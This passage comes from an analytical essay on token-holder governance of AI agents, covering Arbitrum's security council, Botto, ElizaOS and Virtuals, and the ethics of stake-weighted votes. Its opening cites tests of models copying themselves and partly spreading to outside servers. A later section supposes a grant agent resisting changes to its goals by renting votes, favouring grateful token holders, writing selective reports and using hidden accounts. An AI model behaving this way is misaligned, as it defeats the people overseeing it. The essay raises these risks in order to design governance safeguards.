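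Even control of the server may not last. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models created live copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not all, partly because of identity checks. Their failure to finish is a weak safeguard while models are improving quickly. If an agent had its own money and ran on servers nobody in the group could reach, the members would have no operator to instruct.

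### Five weeks for one decision

A vote that binds the operator can still come too late. An Arbitrum proposal spends at least a week on the forum, then goes to an off-chain vote and finally to a binding on-chain vote. Entropy Advisors' *Arbitrum DAO* (2025) estimates that the process takes about five weeks if all goes smoothly, and often much longer.

An agent that takes one action a minute takes 50,400 actions in five weeks. If members of Mara's group discovered that the grant agent was paying fraudsters, a five-week vote would run into a second month, so the agent could spend two months' budget, or $100,000, before the result took effect. The spending cap limits that loss, but nothing similar limits the damage from an agent that publishes false statements or inserts flaws into other people's software.

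Faster votes are risky too, and attackers have used both Beanstalk's emergency rule and Neutron's fast-track vote. Automatic limits are quicker than any vote. Allen and colleagues suggest caps on how much or how often an agent may pay, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending speeds up abnormally. These limits work on things a program can count, so a circuit breaker would not suspend an agent that paid the usual amount, at the usual pace, to the wrong people.

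Many groups therefore let a small council act without waiting for a vote. The DAO elects the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*. Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP 6* (2023) set out elections for six of the seats every six months. Nine members must approve an action. In an emergency, the council can change Arbitrum's core contracts immediately. Its other decisions skip the vote but still go through the delays that normally follow one, according to Arbitrum DAO.

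The council can act very quickly. In October 2025, it completed an emergency repair about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation alerted it, according to the post *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026, it took less than three days to fix a flaw in one of the timelock contracts used in Arbitrum's voting system (*Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026).

### The freeze of April 2026

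On 18 April 2026, an attacker stole tokens worth $292 million from Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that the suspect is North Korea's Lazarus Group. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, were at an address on Arbitrum. Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's Security Council took that ether with input from law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

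The council had no key to the attacker's address. Its announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes how it moved the money anyway:

1. It altered a contract on Ethereum that passes transactions to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction in someone else's name.
2. It used the function to send the attacker's ether to a holding address.
3. It restored the original contract.

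The three steps ran as a single operation. Only Arbitrum's governance process could release the ether afterwards.

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) proposed that the DAO use the ether to compensate the victims. About 91% of the votes in the off-chain round supported this, and nearly all the rest were abstentions. According to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order*, another 35 days of voting, waiting periods and messages between blockchains remained before any ether could move.

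Gerstein, a lawyer for people who hold US court judgments against North Korea, posted a notice in the proposal's forum thread that restrained the DAO from handing over the ether. A court later allowed a transfer to a wallet controlled by the company Aave LLC, which would hold the ether while the case continued. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, the order allowed people to vote on the transfer without breaching the notice. The proposers rewrote their proposal to match the order, and the binding vote opened.

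### What is left to the voters

Token holders can fairly reply that they are still in control. They elect the council and can replace half of it every six months, and the council could not spend the ether it had frozen unless they approved. Several forum members praised the council for acting when a vote would have taken too long.

Others worried about the method. Robby Greenfield, commenting below the announcement, pointed out that the power to act in anyone's name could be used for more than recovering stolen money. Another member objected that the council had published no criteria for using that power. The council had decided to take the ether before members voted, so they voted only on where it should go.

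The council has since used its powers more widely. In October 2026, it stopped people from activating new programs of one type on Arbitrum because of concern about AI attacks (채, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*). Later that month, it froze assets stolen from the exchange Binance. The vote to return them was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days (CoinLab, 2026, *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum*), so Binance could not expect the assets back until nearly eight weeks after the freeze.

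The Binance assets included 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token. That is about half of the 150 million votes the proposal needed for quorum. Keeping these tokens from a thief was sensible, but the same technique would work on an honest holder's tokens. Voters can replace the council, but nine of its members could in principle freeze the tokens people would use to vote them out.

Other councils have narrower powers. ENS DAO's *security council* could veto a harmful proposal but could not propose or start anything. Its authority was due to expire in July 2026, and a proposal to renew it for two years failed, according to avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*. A veto protects a treasury because thieves need to get a proposal passed to take the money. It would not stop an AI agent that is already misbehaving, since there would be no proposal to veto.

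A group could let its council suspend its agent but not give it new goals, so that token holders would still set the goals. The group would also have to decide how a suspension ends. If it lapsed after two weeks, the agent would restart before a five-week vote could confirm the suspension. If it lasted until a vote lifted it, the council could keep the agent idle for five weeks whenever it liked. The council would also need access to the agent's server, which a token vote cannot provide by itself.

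Token holders in such a group would control the agent's long-term direction and the council's membership. They would have little control over anything irreversible that happened within a few weeks, and many of an agent's actions, such as sending payments and messages, are hard to reverse.

### An agent that campaigns

An agent with money and a means of communication could influence the people who vote on its goals, even if it were not malicious. Allen and colleagues describe instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. An agent told to maximise treasury growth would usually achieve less growth if members voted to change its goal, so defeating such a proposal would serve its current goal.

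No agent did this in the cases described so far, so the danger is an inference from what agents and vote markets can already do. Suppose Mara's group votes on replacing the grant agent's instructions, and the tokens split as they did over the spending cap, with 450,000 For and 380,000 Against. The agent would need just over 70,000 more votes to block the change. Buying that many tokens would cost at least $70,000, more than its monthly budget. Renting the votes at the price hitmonlee.eth paid at Arbitrum would cost about $110.

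A grant agent could also win votes without buying them, by favouring applicants who own tokens and would be grateful for the money. It might do this without planning to. If token holders score the agent's decisions and developers train it on the scores, training will reward whatever pleases token holders, including giving them grants.

Persuasion is harder to forbid, because members need the agent to explain what it has done. An agent that writes its own monthly report chooses which failures to mention. It could also send each voter a different argument, based on that person's forum posts. The group could hire an independent reviewer to report on the agent, and ban the agent from contacting members while they vote on its future. But the ban works only if the agent cannot open accounts that nobody knows are its own.

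### Why a cap on AI votes is hard to enforce

Xia and colleagues discuss a limit on the combined share of votes held by all AI agents, but no DAO enforces it. In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) instead suggests a cap on each agent, along with human reviewers who could override automated penalties. He describes the whole framework as "purely theoretical".

The first difficulty is choosing what the fraction applies to. A limit of 10% of all the tokens in Mara's group would allow AI agents a million votes. Members cast only 860,000 on the spending cap, so agents could stay within the limit and outvote everyone else. If the limit is 10% of the votes cast, and people cast 860,000, agents can add about 95,000, which is still more than the 70,000 needed to reverse the result.

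A cap on each agent is harder to enforce than to calculate, because an address looks the same whether a person or a program signs for it. Like the caps proposed for Bittensor and Arbitrum, it would also fail if an agent split its tokens among several addresses. The cap would therefore limit only the agents that registered honestly.

The group could require every voter to prove that they are a unique human. World, an identity system co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is one attempt to provide such proof. But a person can pass the check and then let an agent use the account, for a fee or for convenience, so the check doesn't establish who decides how to vote. The requirement would also end the anonymity that many token holders value.

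The line between human and AI votes is blurred. If a member reads an AI summary and follows its advice, the vote is human by any test a contract could apply. Even a perfectly enforced cap on AI votes would cover only the votes that agents cast themselves. The grant agent in the example could own no tokens, pay $110 to people who do, and stay within any cap.

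## Agents that token holders are said to steer

Some projects say that token holders already steer their AI agents, so premise 6 can be compared with practice. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the holders vote on, who carries out the result and what has happened since.

Botto, an AI artist, is the main case. Mario Klingemann, a German artist who works with AI, launched it in October 2021. People who stake its token, BOTTO, govern the project through BottoDAO.

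### One picture out of 70,000

The documentation published by Botto describes a weekly loop:

1. A program combines random words and phrases into prompts, and several image models turn these into as many as 70,000 pictures.
2. A "taste model", trained on past votes to predict what people will like, picks 350 of the pictures.
3. The 350 join about 700 that remain from earlier weeks. Voters see two pictures at a time, choose the one they prefer, and can put extra points behind their favourites.
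4. The picture with the most points goes to auction. The 349 with the fewest points leave the pool.
5. The votes influence the next prompts and help to train the taste model.

Voters have a real effect, since a picture they chose goes on sale almost every week, but they never see 99.5% of the pictures Botto makes. In 2022 Botto made roughly 4,000 pictures a week and showed voters 350 of them, according to *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026), so the share that reaches voters has fallen from nearly 9% to 0.5%. Yu and Wohl call agency in Botto "distributed but asymmetrical". The taste model removes by far the most pictures. Its selection partly reflects voters' preferences, because it is meant to predict their choices, but it also includes some pictures that differ from anything shown before.

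Voting pauses in the last week of each 13-week period, and the taste model searches the millions of pictures Botto has made for the one that best fits the period's previous twelve winners.

### Points for the auction, people for the training

Voting points come mainly from staked tokens. Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* gives the formula:

points = tokens staked × fraction of the week remaining.

A member who stakes 10,000 tokens when the week begins gets 10,000 points, and one who stakes them halfway through gets 5,000. Anyone who withdraws tokens before the week ends loses that week's votes. This stops people from voting with tokens they held only for a snapshot, and it also rules out voting with flash loans. Unspent points expire each week. People without tokens get 100 points a week for logging in, and owners of certain collectibles get more.

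Points decide which picture goes to auction, but the project counts votes differently for training. According to Botto's *FAQ*, spending more points on a picture doesn't increase its weight in training, where "all votes are equal regardless of weight". In the documentation's example, 500 people who each cast one vote for a picture together outweigh one person who casts 2,000. Neither winning the week nor fetching a high price at auction currently affects training.

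Botto, a leading example of an AI agent under a token vote, thus does not weight its training signal by stake. Counting each voter once gives the single person in the example 0.2% of the combined influence, rather than the 80% they would have if training followed the number of votes. In Bittensor, by contrast, the validators with the most stake have the most influence over scores. Botto's approach fits Tsoukalas and Falk's finding that equal weights are more accurate when voters are equally well informed. It also suits a system designed to learn an audience's taste, because another person's opinion adds information that extra tokens held by the same person do not.

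The exact rule is uncertain, because the example would also be true if Botto used square roots, with the 2,000 votes counting as about 45. Outsiders cannot easily check which rule Botto uses, because the weekly voting takes place inside its app and, as Yu and Wohl point out, is not open to inspection, though Botto's formal votes on proposals are public.

Counting people also brings back the problem of fake accounts, which token voting avoids. Someone who logs in through ten social media accounts might count as ten people in training. They would make little money by doing this at Botto, where only people who stake tokens receive a share of the proceeds. People would have much more reason to try it with an agent that awarded grants or chose suppliers.

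Stake still affects training indirectly. The pictures with the fewest points leave the pool each week, so large holders help determine which ones stay long enough to collect more votes. However, the mix of image models depends on how many separate votes each model's pictures receive, and a model drops out if its share stays below 5%.

### The cap that holders rejected

In *Inside the BottoDAO*, Simon Hudson, who leads BottoDAO, told Meier that 100 to 200 people typically vote each week and that the DAO is structurally "a plutocratic system". With so few voters, one holder can decide which picture is auctioned that week. If 150 people without tokens each put their 100 free points behind the same picture, a single holder with 20,000 staked tokens can outvote their combined 15,000 points.

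Botto's voters share 40% of auction revenue in proportion to the points they spend, whichever picture they choose. This encourages large holders to vote, because they give up income if they stay out to let others decide.

The payments do less to encourage careful judgement. If choosing a better picture raised the auction price by $1,000, a voter who had spent 1% of the points would receive $4 of the increase. Voters also may not be aiming for a high price. Fortune's *An 'inverse cyborg' named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025) quotes Klingemann asking whether people vote by their own taste or for what they think will sell.

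In May 2026, *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed that no wallet could put more than 100,000 points on one picture in a week. The forum version explains that a large enough holder could otherwise decide the weekly auction regardless of what the wider community preferred. Token holders rejected the cap by 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million.

Under the rules in Botto's *Snapshot Votes*, votes on such proposals are proportional to staked tokens, the quorum is 500,000, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. The holders whom the cap would have restrained therefore each had more votes than other holders on whether to adopt it. The totals don't show who defeated it, and holders had a legitimate reason to vote against it, because they could have evaded the cap by using a second wallet.

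In the same three days, members approved, with 84.4% of the votes, extra points for people who own several "Pipes", collectibles that each yield 1,575 points a week. In *BIP-97*, MannyBotto had named concentration among large holders as a risk of this change and had counted partly on the cap to reduce it, but the cap failed. Members were also voting on *BIP-98* (MannyBotto, 2026), a proposal to shrink the pool from more than 1,000 pictures to 512 so that each would get more attention. It had 71.9% support five hours before the vote closed.

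The voters have not always decided who else may vote. In June, MannyBotto acknowledged in *BIP-103* that nine collections of access passes had appeared without the DAO's approval. Each pass was worth 700 points a week, seven times what an ordinary visitor gets. MannyBotto asked members to approve the passes retroactively and promised to seek permission for any new ones.

### Large holders who lend out their points

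Botto then tried a voluntary remedy. MannyBotto conceded in *BIP-100* that the weakness of one token, one vote is "the ability to buy governance power rather than earn it by reputation". Many large holders had chosen not to use all their points, but others still cast enough votes to outweigh smaller holders.

Botto's pools reverse the usual form of delegation, with one large holder lending points to many people:

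1. A member with at least 10,000 staked tokens opens a pool and puts points into it.
2. The member decides who may join, how many points each person may use and how to divide the rewards.
3. The people who join vote with the pool's points as well as their own.
4. At least 5% of the pool's earnings goes towards buying BOTTO tokens and destroying them. The creator and the voters share the rest.

If a pool earns 1,000 tokens, the minimum deduction puts 50 tokens' worth towards the purchases. If the creator takes 30% of the rest, the creator gets 285 tokens and the voters share 665.

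*BIP-100* passed on 11 June 2026 with 2.97 million tokens for and none against, eleven days after the cap failed. The cap would have taken power away from large holders, whereas a pool lets them lend it on their own terms for a week at a time and keep earning while they do. An earlier draft would have let anyone with points open a pool, but the version that passed restricts this to members with 10,000 tokens.

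Pools could still widen participation considerably. The plan's target was 500 new participants and twice as many weekly voters within two months of the first phase. Hudson hopes holders will lend points to art schools and museums. But a pool's creator picks its members, and could pick people who share the creator's taste. The proposal also lists as an advantage that holders can open a pool for a single wallet of their own, which is convenient for security but doesn't give anyone else power.

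Under the proposal, people with a good reputation would also get a larger say in Botto's training. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that extra points don't count in training. If the statement is accurate, pools can affect training only by getting more people to vote or by changing which pictures stay up for voting.

### The Guardian's code

Klingemann is Botto's "Guardian" and, according to the documentation, the only person who works on the AI part of the code. His job is to prevent direct human interference with the pictures, adjust how the system uses votes so that it learns as well as possible, and add the capabilities that the DAO decides on. Token holders who vote to change Botto therefore depend on him to make the change, and he also decides how their weekly choices become training data.

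Hudson acknowledges that people give the project the benefit of the doubt because they trust Klingemann. That trust may be well placed, but it comes from one artist's reputation, and token holders cannot secure it by buying more tokens.

Token holders have chosen to enlarge the Guardian's role. In a July 2024 proposal, *BIP-55*, verox.eth (2024) argued that new image models appear unpredictably and that Botto's formal process might miss good ones. The proposal let the Guardian add models and prompting techniques without a vote, and it passed with about 790,000 tokens for and none against. The models must be open-source and may enter only at the start of a period. Each starts with 15% of the voting pool and is removed if its share is below 5% at the end of the period. Holders gave up the initial choice of these models but can still remove one through their votes.

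Token holders may give up more control. In May 2026, members approved a trial that MannyBotto proposed in *BIP-96*, with 3.25 million tokens for and none against. Each week, Botto names its own choice from the 20 pictures with the most support and publishes its reasons, but the picture with the most points still goes to auction. If a later vote made Botto's choice binding, token holders would draw up the shortlist and the taste model would pick the winner.

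Members have discussed publishing all the code so that anyone could copy the system. Until that happens, holders who disagree with how the Guardian runs the art engine can propose a change or sell their tokens, but they can't run their own copy of the artist.

One outside critique of Botto is that ordinary voters do the unpaid work of labelling training data while insiders and wealthy holders govern. The weekly vote can fairly be described as labelling, since AI developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Only voters without a stake are unpaid, because stakers who vote share the auction revenue. The critique also groups insiders with wealthy holders, although their powers differ. Large holders can decide a formal vote but cannot rewrite the taste model. Klingemann can change how the taste model learns, but he needs the holders' approval for a new architecture,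 at least under the project's rules.

Botto's weekly vote supports a narrow version of premise 6. Holders choose among finished pictures, the system puts their choice up for auction, and a poor choice does little harm because they vote again a week later. The method would not transfer easily to Mara's grant agent. Members would have to vote on finished lists of grants before any money went out, so the agent would no longer act without their approval.

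### A fund that an AI was supposed to run

ElizaOS began in October 2024 as ai16z, a play on a16z, the short name of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had no connection with the project and later demanded that it change its name. The project's website, *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, advertised "the first DAO led by AI agents", which would invest the group's money.

According to the website, holders with enough tokens could pitch investments to the agents, which would decide how far to trust each person's advice. Nobody could create more tokens unless the DAO voted for it. So even by the project's own account, holders could at most advise the agents on investments, not vote on them. The vote on new tokens protected holders' share of the fund but gave the agents no instructions.

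The token reached a total value of about $2.5 billion, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, put the peak value of the fund's investments at about $23 million, less than 1% of the token's peak value.

Yu and colleagues compared the profits and losses of 11 such projects' treasuries with those of their token holders. At the end of February 2026, the ai16z treasury was still in profit, mostly on paper, but two-thirds of the 323,320 wallets that had held the token had lost money on it. At Truth Terminal, the treasury had lost money while token holders as a group were ahead. Across all 11 projects, the treasuries were up $34.3 million and the holders were down $191.7 million.

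This counts against premise 2, which assumes that holders lose money when their agent does badly. These holders' gains and losses depended on when they bought and sold and on enthusiasm for AI tokens, so a holder could profit from a badly run fund or lose money on a successful one. The figures are estimates from daily balances, which don't distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, but their results are not favorable to the sector.

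Yu and colleagues also could not tell whether an agent's software had started a trade or a person had signed it by hand, because public records show only what the agent's wallet bought. The ElizaOS software is public, but the configuration of each agent built with it is not. Members of the ElizaOS team told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. If people were making the decisions, a vote to instruct the agent would have been directed at software that wasn't choosing the trades.

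A proposed class action in April 2026 accused Shaw Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others of marketing a fund as governed by an independent AI agent when Walters and other insiders controlled it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

The complaint also concerned the token supply, the one matter on which the website had promised holders a vote. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the complaint alleges that in October and November 2025 the project replaced its 1.1 billion tokens with 11 billion of a new kind, only 60% of which went to existing holders, and that it had not disclosed this beforehand. Someone with 1% of the old tokens would have received 0.6% of the new ones. If this is true, the promised vote failed to protect holders from dilution, because the project could replace the token instead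 of creating more of it.

Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. Eliza Labs settled by handing over the remaining treasury and other available funds. In August 2026, Walters declared the token dead and announced the foundation behind it was winding down. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement doesn't establish who controlled the agent.

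By then the tokens were worth about $305,000 in total. Walters kept the intellectual property and plans to continue developing the software without a token. Anyone can use the open-source code, whether or not they bought tokens.

### Two kinds of token at Virtuals Protocol

Virtuals Protocol is a platform where developers create AI agents and sell tokens attached to them. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. Xia and colleagues found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of the total market value of a sample of 13 AI agent projects with tokens.

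The platform has its own token, VIRTUAL, and each agent has a separate one. People must acquire VIRTUAL before they can buy an agent's token. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes a plan for smaller organisations called SubDAOs, in which members stake tokens and delegate them to validators, who vote and can incur penalties. The paper treats this as a functional design for governing agents, but a design is not evidence that any vote has changed what an agent does.

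According to DefiLlama's *$VIRTUAL Token Rights*, people who lock up VIRTUAL receive veVIRTUAL, which lets them vote on the platform's strategy, use of capital and upgrades. They can't delegate these votes, and they receive no dividends or share of revenue. Anyone with more than 0.10% of all veVIRTUAL can submit a proposal.

These rights apply to the platform, and someone who buys only an agent's token does not acquire them, however many they own. DefiLlama's list covers only VIRTUAL, so it does not rule out a vote among holders of an individual agent's token. But Yu and colleagues explain that the developer chooses which tools an agent has. Unless the developer has agreed to follow a vote, a holder who wants the agent to stop making risky trades can only ask for that change.

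An agent's token may also represent little property. The token of Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, reached a total value of about $22.7 million, but the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244. Buyers were paying almost entirely for the hope that the agent would succeed or that they could resell the token at a higher price. Xia and colleagues cite research finding that AI tokens in general are used mainly for speculation.

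Many of these agents may also do little that needs steering. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects and found that only three actively traded pooled money. Five offered advice or simulated trades, and two followed passive strategies. The Virtuals team told the researchers that few agents on the platform could make advanced trades on their own.

A newer project, MoltDAO, lets people and AI agents submit proposals and vote. Voting weight is based on USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The project runs on a test network, where coins have no market value, so its votes can show whether the software works but not how people or agents behave when a decision could cost them money.

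| Project | What token holders could decide | What others controlled | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botto: weekly votes | Which picture goes to auction in 12 weeks out of 13. Their choices also train the system, reportedly without regard to stake | The taste model selects the 350 new pictures, and the Guardian maintains the code | The winning picture normally goes to auction each week |
| Botto: formal votes | Rules, new capabilities and spending | The Guardian makes changes to the AI code and may add image models without a vote | Holders rejected a cap on points and approved pools |
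| ElizaOS | The creation of new tokens, according to its website | Investments: the agents controlled them according to the project, and insiders did according to the lawsuit | The project settled, and its foundation began winding down in August 2026 |
| Virtuals Protocol | The platform's strategy, capital and upgrades, if they lock up VIRTUAL | Each agent's developer chooses its tools | More than 17,000 agents launched by September 2025 |

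## Whether token holders have the right to decide

Suppose an AI agent has 1,000 token holders with equal holdings and one million users who own no tokens. The holders vote on a change to the agent that would bring each of them $100 and cost each user $1. All 1,000 vote Yes, nobody has bought or borrowed a vote, and the operator installs the change. The holders gain $100,000 and the users lose $1,000,000, so the two groups together are $900,000 poorer.

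The vote was robust, since nobody captured it and the operator carried it out. Any complaint must therefore be about premise 7 of the argument for token voting, that token holders are entitled to decide. Advocates could give users four reasons to accept the result: the holders own the agent, the people involved agreed to the rule and can leave, those with more at risk should have more say, and the rule governs well.

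### Directing what one owns

The ownership argument depends on two premises, that people may direct what they own and that token holders own the agent. The second is often false. Shaw Walters kept the intellectual property of ElizaOS after declaring its token dead, and buyers of an agent's token on Virtuals may get no rights over the agent. But a project could fix this by giving token holders legal title to the agent, so the objection applies to particular tokens rather than to token voting in general.

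The first premise has a limit that no contract among the holders can remove. A lorry's owner may choose its driver and route, but may not send it through a neighbour's garden. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that individual rights protect a person's control over matters in which only that person has an interest, such as their own thoughts and movements. Groups have the same freedom over joint activities that concern only their members. Once an activity harms other people, as pollution does, those people have a claim too. On this view, ownership lets holders spend their own treasury as they like, but gives the million users no reason to accept a loss.

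An advocate can reply that owners cost other people money all the time. A baker who raises the price of bread leaves every customer a little poorer, and nobody thinks the customers should have voted on it. This is a good reply, and it means that how the users lose their dollar matters. If the agent openly raises its fee by $1, the users are like the baker's customers. If it earns the money by selling their private messages, it takes something that was theirs, and owning the agent doesn't entitle anyone to that. The comparison also depends on users being able to switch to another agent, as customers can go to another baker.

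### Agreeing to the rule and being free to leave

Consent is a fairly strong argument for holding token holders to the results of stake-weighted votes. Members of Mara's group knew when they bought their tokens that larger holdings would carry more votes. Anyone who dislikes a decision can sell, or can copy the open-source code and start a rival. Ethereum Classic exists because some people rejected the rescue of The DAO's investors.

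Selling tokens and copying the code are both more limited ways to leave than they seem. A holder who sells after a harmful vote gets only the reduced price. A copy of the code doesn't include the treasury, the customers or the permissions that users have granted, and some projects, such as Botto, don't publish all their code.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that being able to leave gives people real power. They think it can replace a vote only in large, anonymous groups, and only when the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in any complex way. A vote or a discussion conveys more than a departure does. They are even more sceptical that joining a group freely justifies how power is distributed within it. Poverty pushes some people into bad jobs, and leaving a job is usually expensive.

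Users without tokens are in a worse position, because they can neither vote nor sell. Perhaps they consent by using the service. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered a legal version of that argument in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), after users of a crypto lending and trading service lost money in a theft. The defendants argued that the users had accepted terms that barred their claim. The link to those terms was in small type at the bottom of the homepage, beneath at least eighteen other links, and users could start trading without clicking "I agree". The court found that the users had no notice of the terms and were not bound by them.

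That ruling concerned contract law, not political legitimacy, but the reasoning also applies here because nobody can agree to a rule they had no chance to learn about. Even a user who had clicked "I agree" would have accepted a set of terms, which is quite different from accepting every future vote by people they have never met.

Users can still leave for a competitor, if there is one, but someone who would need an hour to move their account will not do it to save $1. The agent in the example could therefore take $1 from each of a million people and lose almost none of them.

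### Two meanings of "stake"

The third argument is that people with more at risk should have more say, and that holders with more tokens have more at risk. The first, moral claim has serious philosophical support. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". They think this explains practices that equal voting does not, such as leaving local decisions to local people, and they count shareholder votes among its applications. Under this principle, equal votes in a national election are a special case, appropriate because the result matters about equally to every citizen.

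They use "stakes" to mean how far the options affect a person's interests, understood as human flourishing "rather than in narrow financial terms". In token voting, a stake is a number of tokens. The argument uses the first sense to justify giving votes to people with stakes, and the second to identify those people. But someone with no tokens can have a great deal to lose, and an empty voter can hold many tokens and have nothing to lose.

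In the opening example, if votes were proportional to interests, each holder would have 100 votes and each user one, and the change would lose 1,000,000 to 100,000. Under the token vote, it passed with no votes against.

Giving people votes in proportion to their interests doesn't always favour the larger group. Suppose another change would cost each of the 1,000 holders $2,000 and bring each of the million users $1. With one vote per person, it would pass by a thousand to one, although it would cost the holders $2 million and bring the users only $1 million. With proportional votes, it would fail by two to one. Advocates of token voting are right that owners may need protection from a majority with little at stake.

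Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three reasons for their principle. Equal respect is one: letting barely affected people outvote those whose lives a decision will change shows the latter little respect, even if everyone has the same vote. Another is autonomy, since people have more control over their own lives if they have most power over what affects them most. The last is a theorem about the quality of decisions. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, it gives person *i* a voting weight of

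|*f*(*Iᵢ*(*x*)) − *f*(*Iᵢ*(*y*))|,

where *Iᵢ*(*x*) measures how well that person's interests fare under *x*. The function *f* can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is always the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) over all the people.

The rule also removes the cycles that can make an agent's priorities depend on the order of the votes. Take 100 people choosing the grant agent's top priority, with the benefit to each person as follows and *f* leaving the figures unchanged:

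| People | Security repairs | New features | Manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total benefit | 525 | 670 | 565 |

With one vote each, these people produce the same cycle as the three blocs of token holders did earlier. With weighted votes, features beat repairs by 350 to 205 and manuals by 355 to 250, while manuals beat repairs by 440 to 400. This gives the order features, manuals, repairs, which matches the order of the totals.

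The weights in this calculation change with the question. Each of the 40 people in the first row has two votes when the choice is between repairs and features, but ten when it is between repairs and manuals. A token holder would have the same number of votes on both questions. So even in a group where only token holders are affected, token balances match people's interests only when a decision affects every token equally, as a dividend would.

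One objection is that nobody can measure interests this precisely, and that voting would be unnecessary if somebody could. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers, and the vote reveals the preference. They offer the principle as a guide and do not insist on exact proportions.

A better objection from advocates of token voting is that, in practice, any scheme that gives users a say has to guard against fake accounts. But this justifies using token holdings as a rough measure of people's interests only when holders make up most of the people affected. If a million people who hold no tokens lose money, token holdings don't measure their interests even roughly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that older voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the assumption that political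 decisions concerned only taxpayers. Limiting the vote to token holders similarly assumes that what an agent does concerns only them.

Philosophers who accept proportional votes disagree about how to weight the votes of affected people. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion is open to serious objections and defend a different one based on the value of personal autonomy. A token balance does not show who the affected people are.

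### Everyone affected, or only those who must obey

These proposals rest on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to the fact that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control.

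Critics find the principle too broad. An agent that trades wheat has some effect on the price of bread in many countries, and a new bakery affects the old one across the street. Taken literally, the principle would give nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision. Proportional weights reduce the problem, because people who are barely affected get very little voting weight, but somebody would still have to find and count all those voters.

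A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people who are subject to the rules a group makes. This suits token holders better, because customers have no duty to obey an agent. Nor does a job applicant the agent turns down, even though the rejection may change the applicant's life more than most laws do. But the principle doesn't exclude all users. If an agent runs a payment network and can freeze accounts, people must follow its rules to reach their own money, so they look much more like subjects than customers.

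Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the rival all-subjected principle sympathetically and find serious difficulties in even its best version. They suggest that the best way to resolve these difficulties might be to treat the principle as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. If they are right, token holders can't dismiss the claims of affected outsiders on the grounds that those outsiders don't have to obey their decisions.

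In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) distinguishes between who may vote in a democracy (its range) and what they may vote on (its scope). Goodin argues that in an ideal world the range could be unlimited, but the scope should still have limits. Limiting what token holders may decide about an agent would protect people whom it isn't feasible to enrol as voters. For example, holders could choose between investment strategies but not approve the sale of users' messages, however large the majority.

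### Judging the rule by its results

One could instead argue that a voting rule is justified if it governs well. The evidence from DAOs is of limited help in judging this, because it mostly covers deposits, token prices and stolen funds, which reflect harm to outsiders only when it also hurts investors. By these measures, the change in the opening example would count as a success.

Anyone who defends token holders' right to decide by pointing to good results has to specify whose standard defines a good result. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people disagree too deeply about morality for anyone simply to give AI systems the correct values, and that the task is instead to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. Token holders may call a result good by a standard that the agent's users reject.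 The philosopher Seth Lazar separates what people use power for, how they exercise it, and whether they have a right to it. A good decision shows that token holders used their power for a good purpose, but not that they exercised it properly or had a right to it.

If the results for everyone count, the argument is against token voting, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem shows that votes in proportion to interests produce the best total. Low turnout can sometimes have a similar effect to weighting votes this way. In their example, a minority of 40% has much more to lose than the other 60%, and wins because enough of the majority don't vote. But abstention by indifferent token holders can't help a user who has no vote.

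Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject expertise as a ground for extra votes, because knowing more about a subject gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should gain influence by persuading people. On this view, even if token holders understand the agent better than users do, that does not entitle them to extra votes. The exception is a group whose members all want the same thing and differ only in what they know, and the formula for weighting jurors by competence depends on the same condition. Token holders and users do not meet it when holders gain from users' losses.

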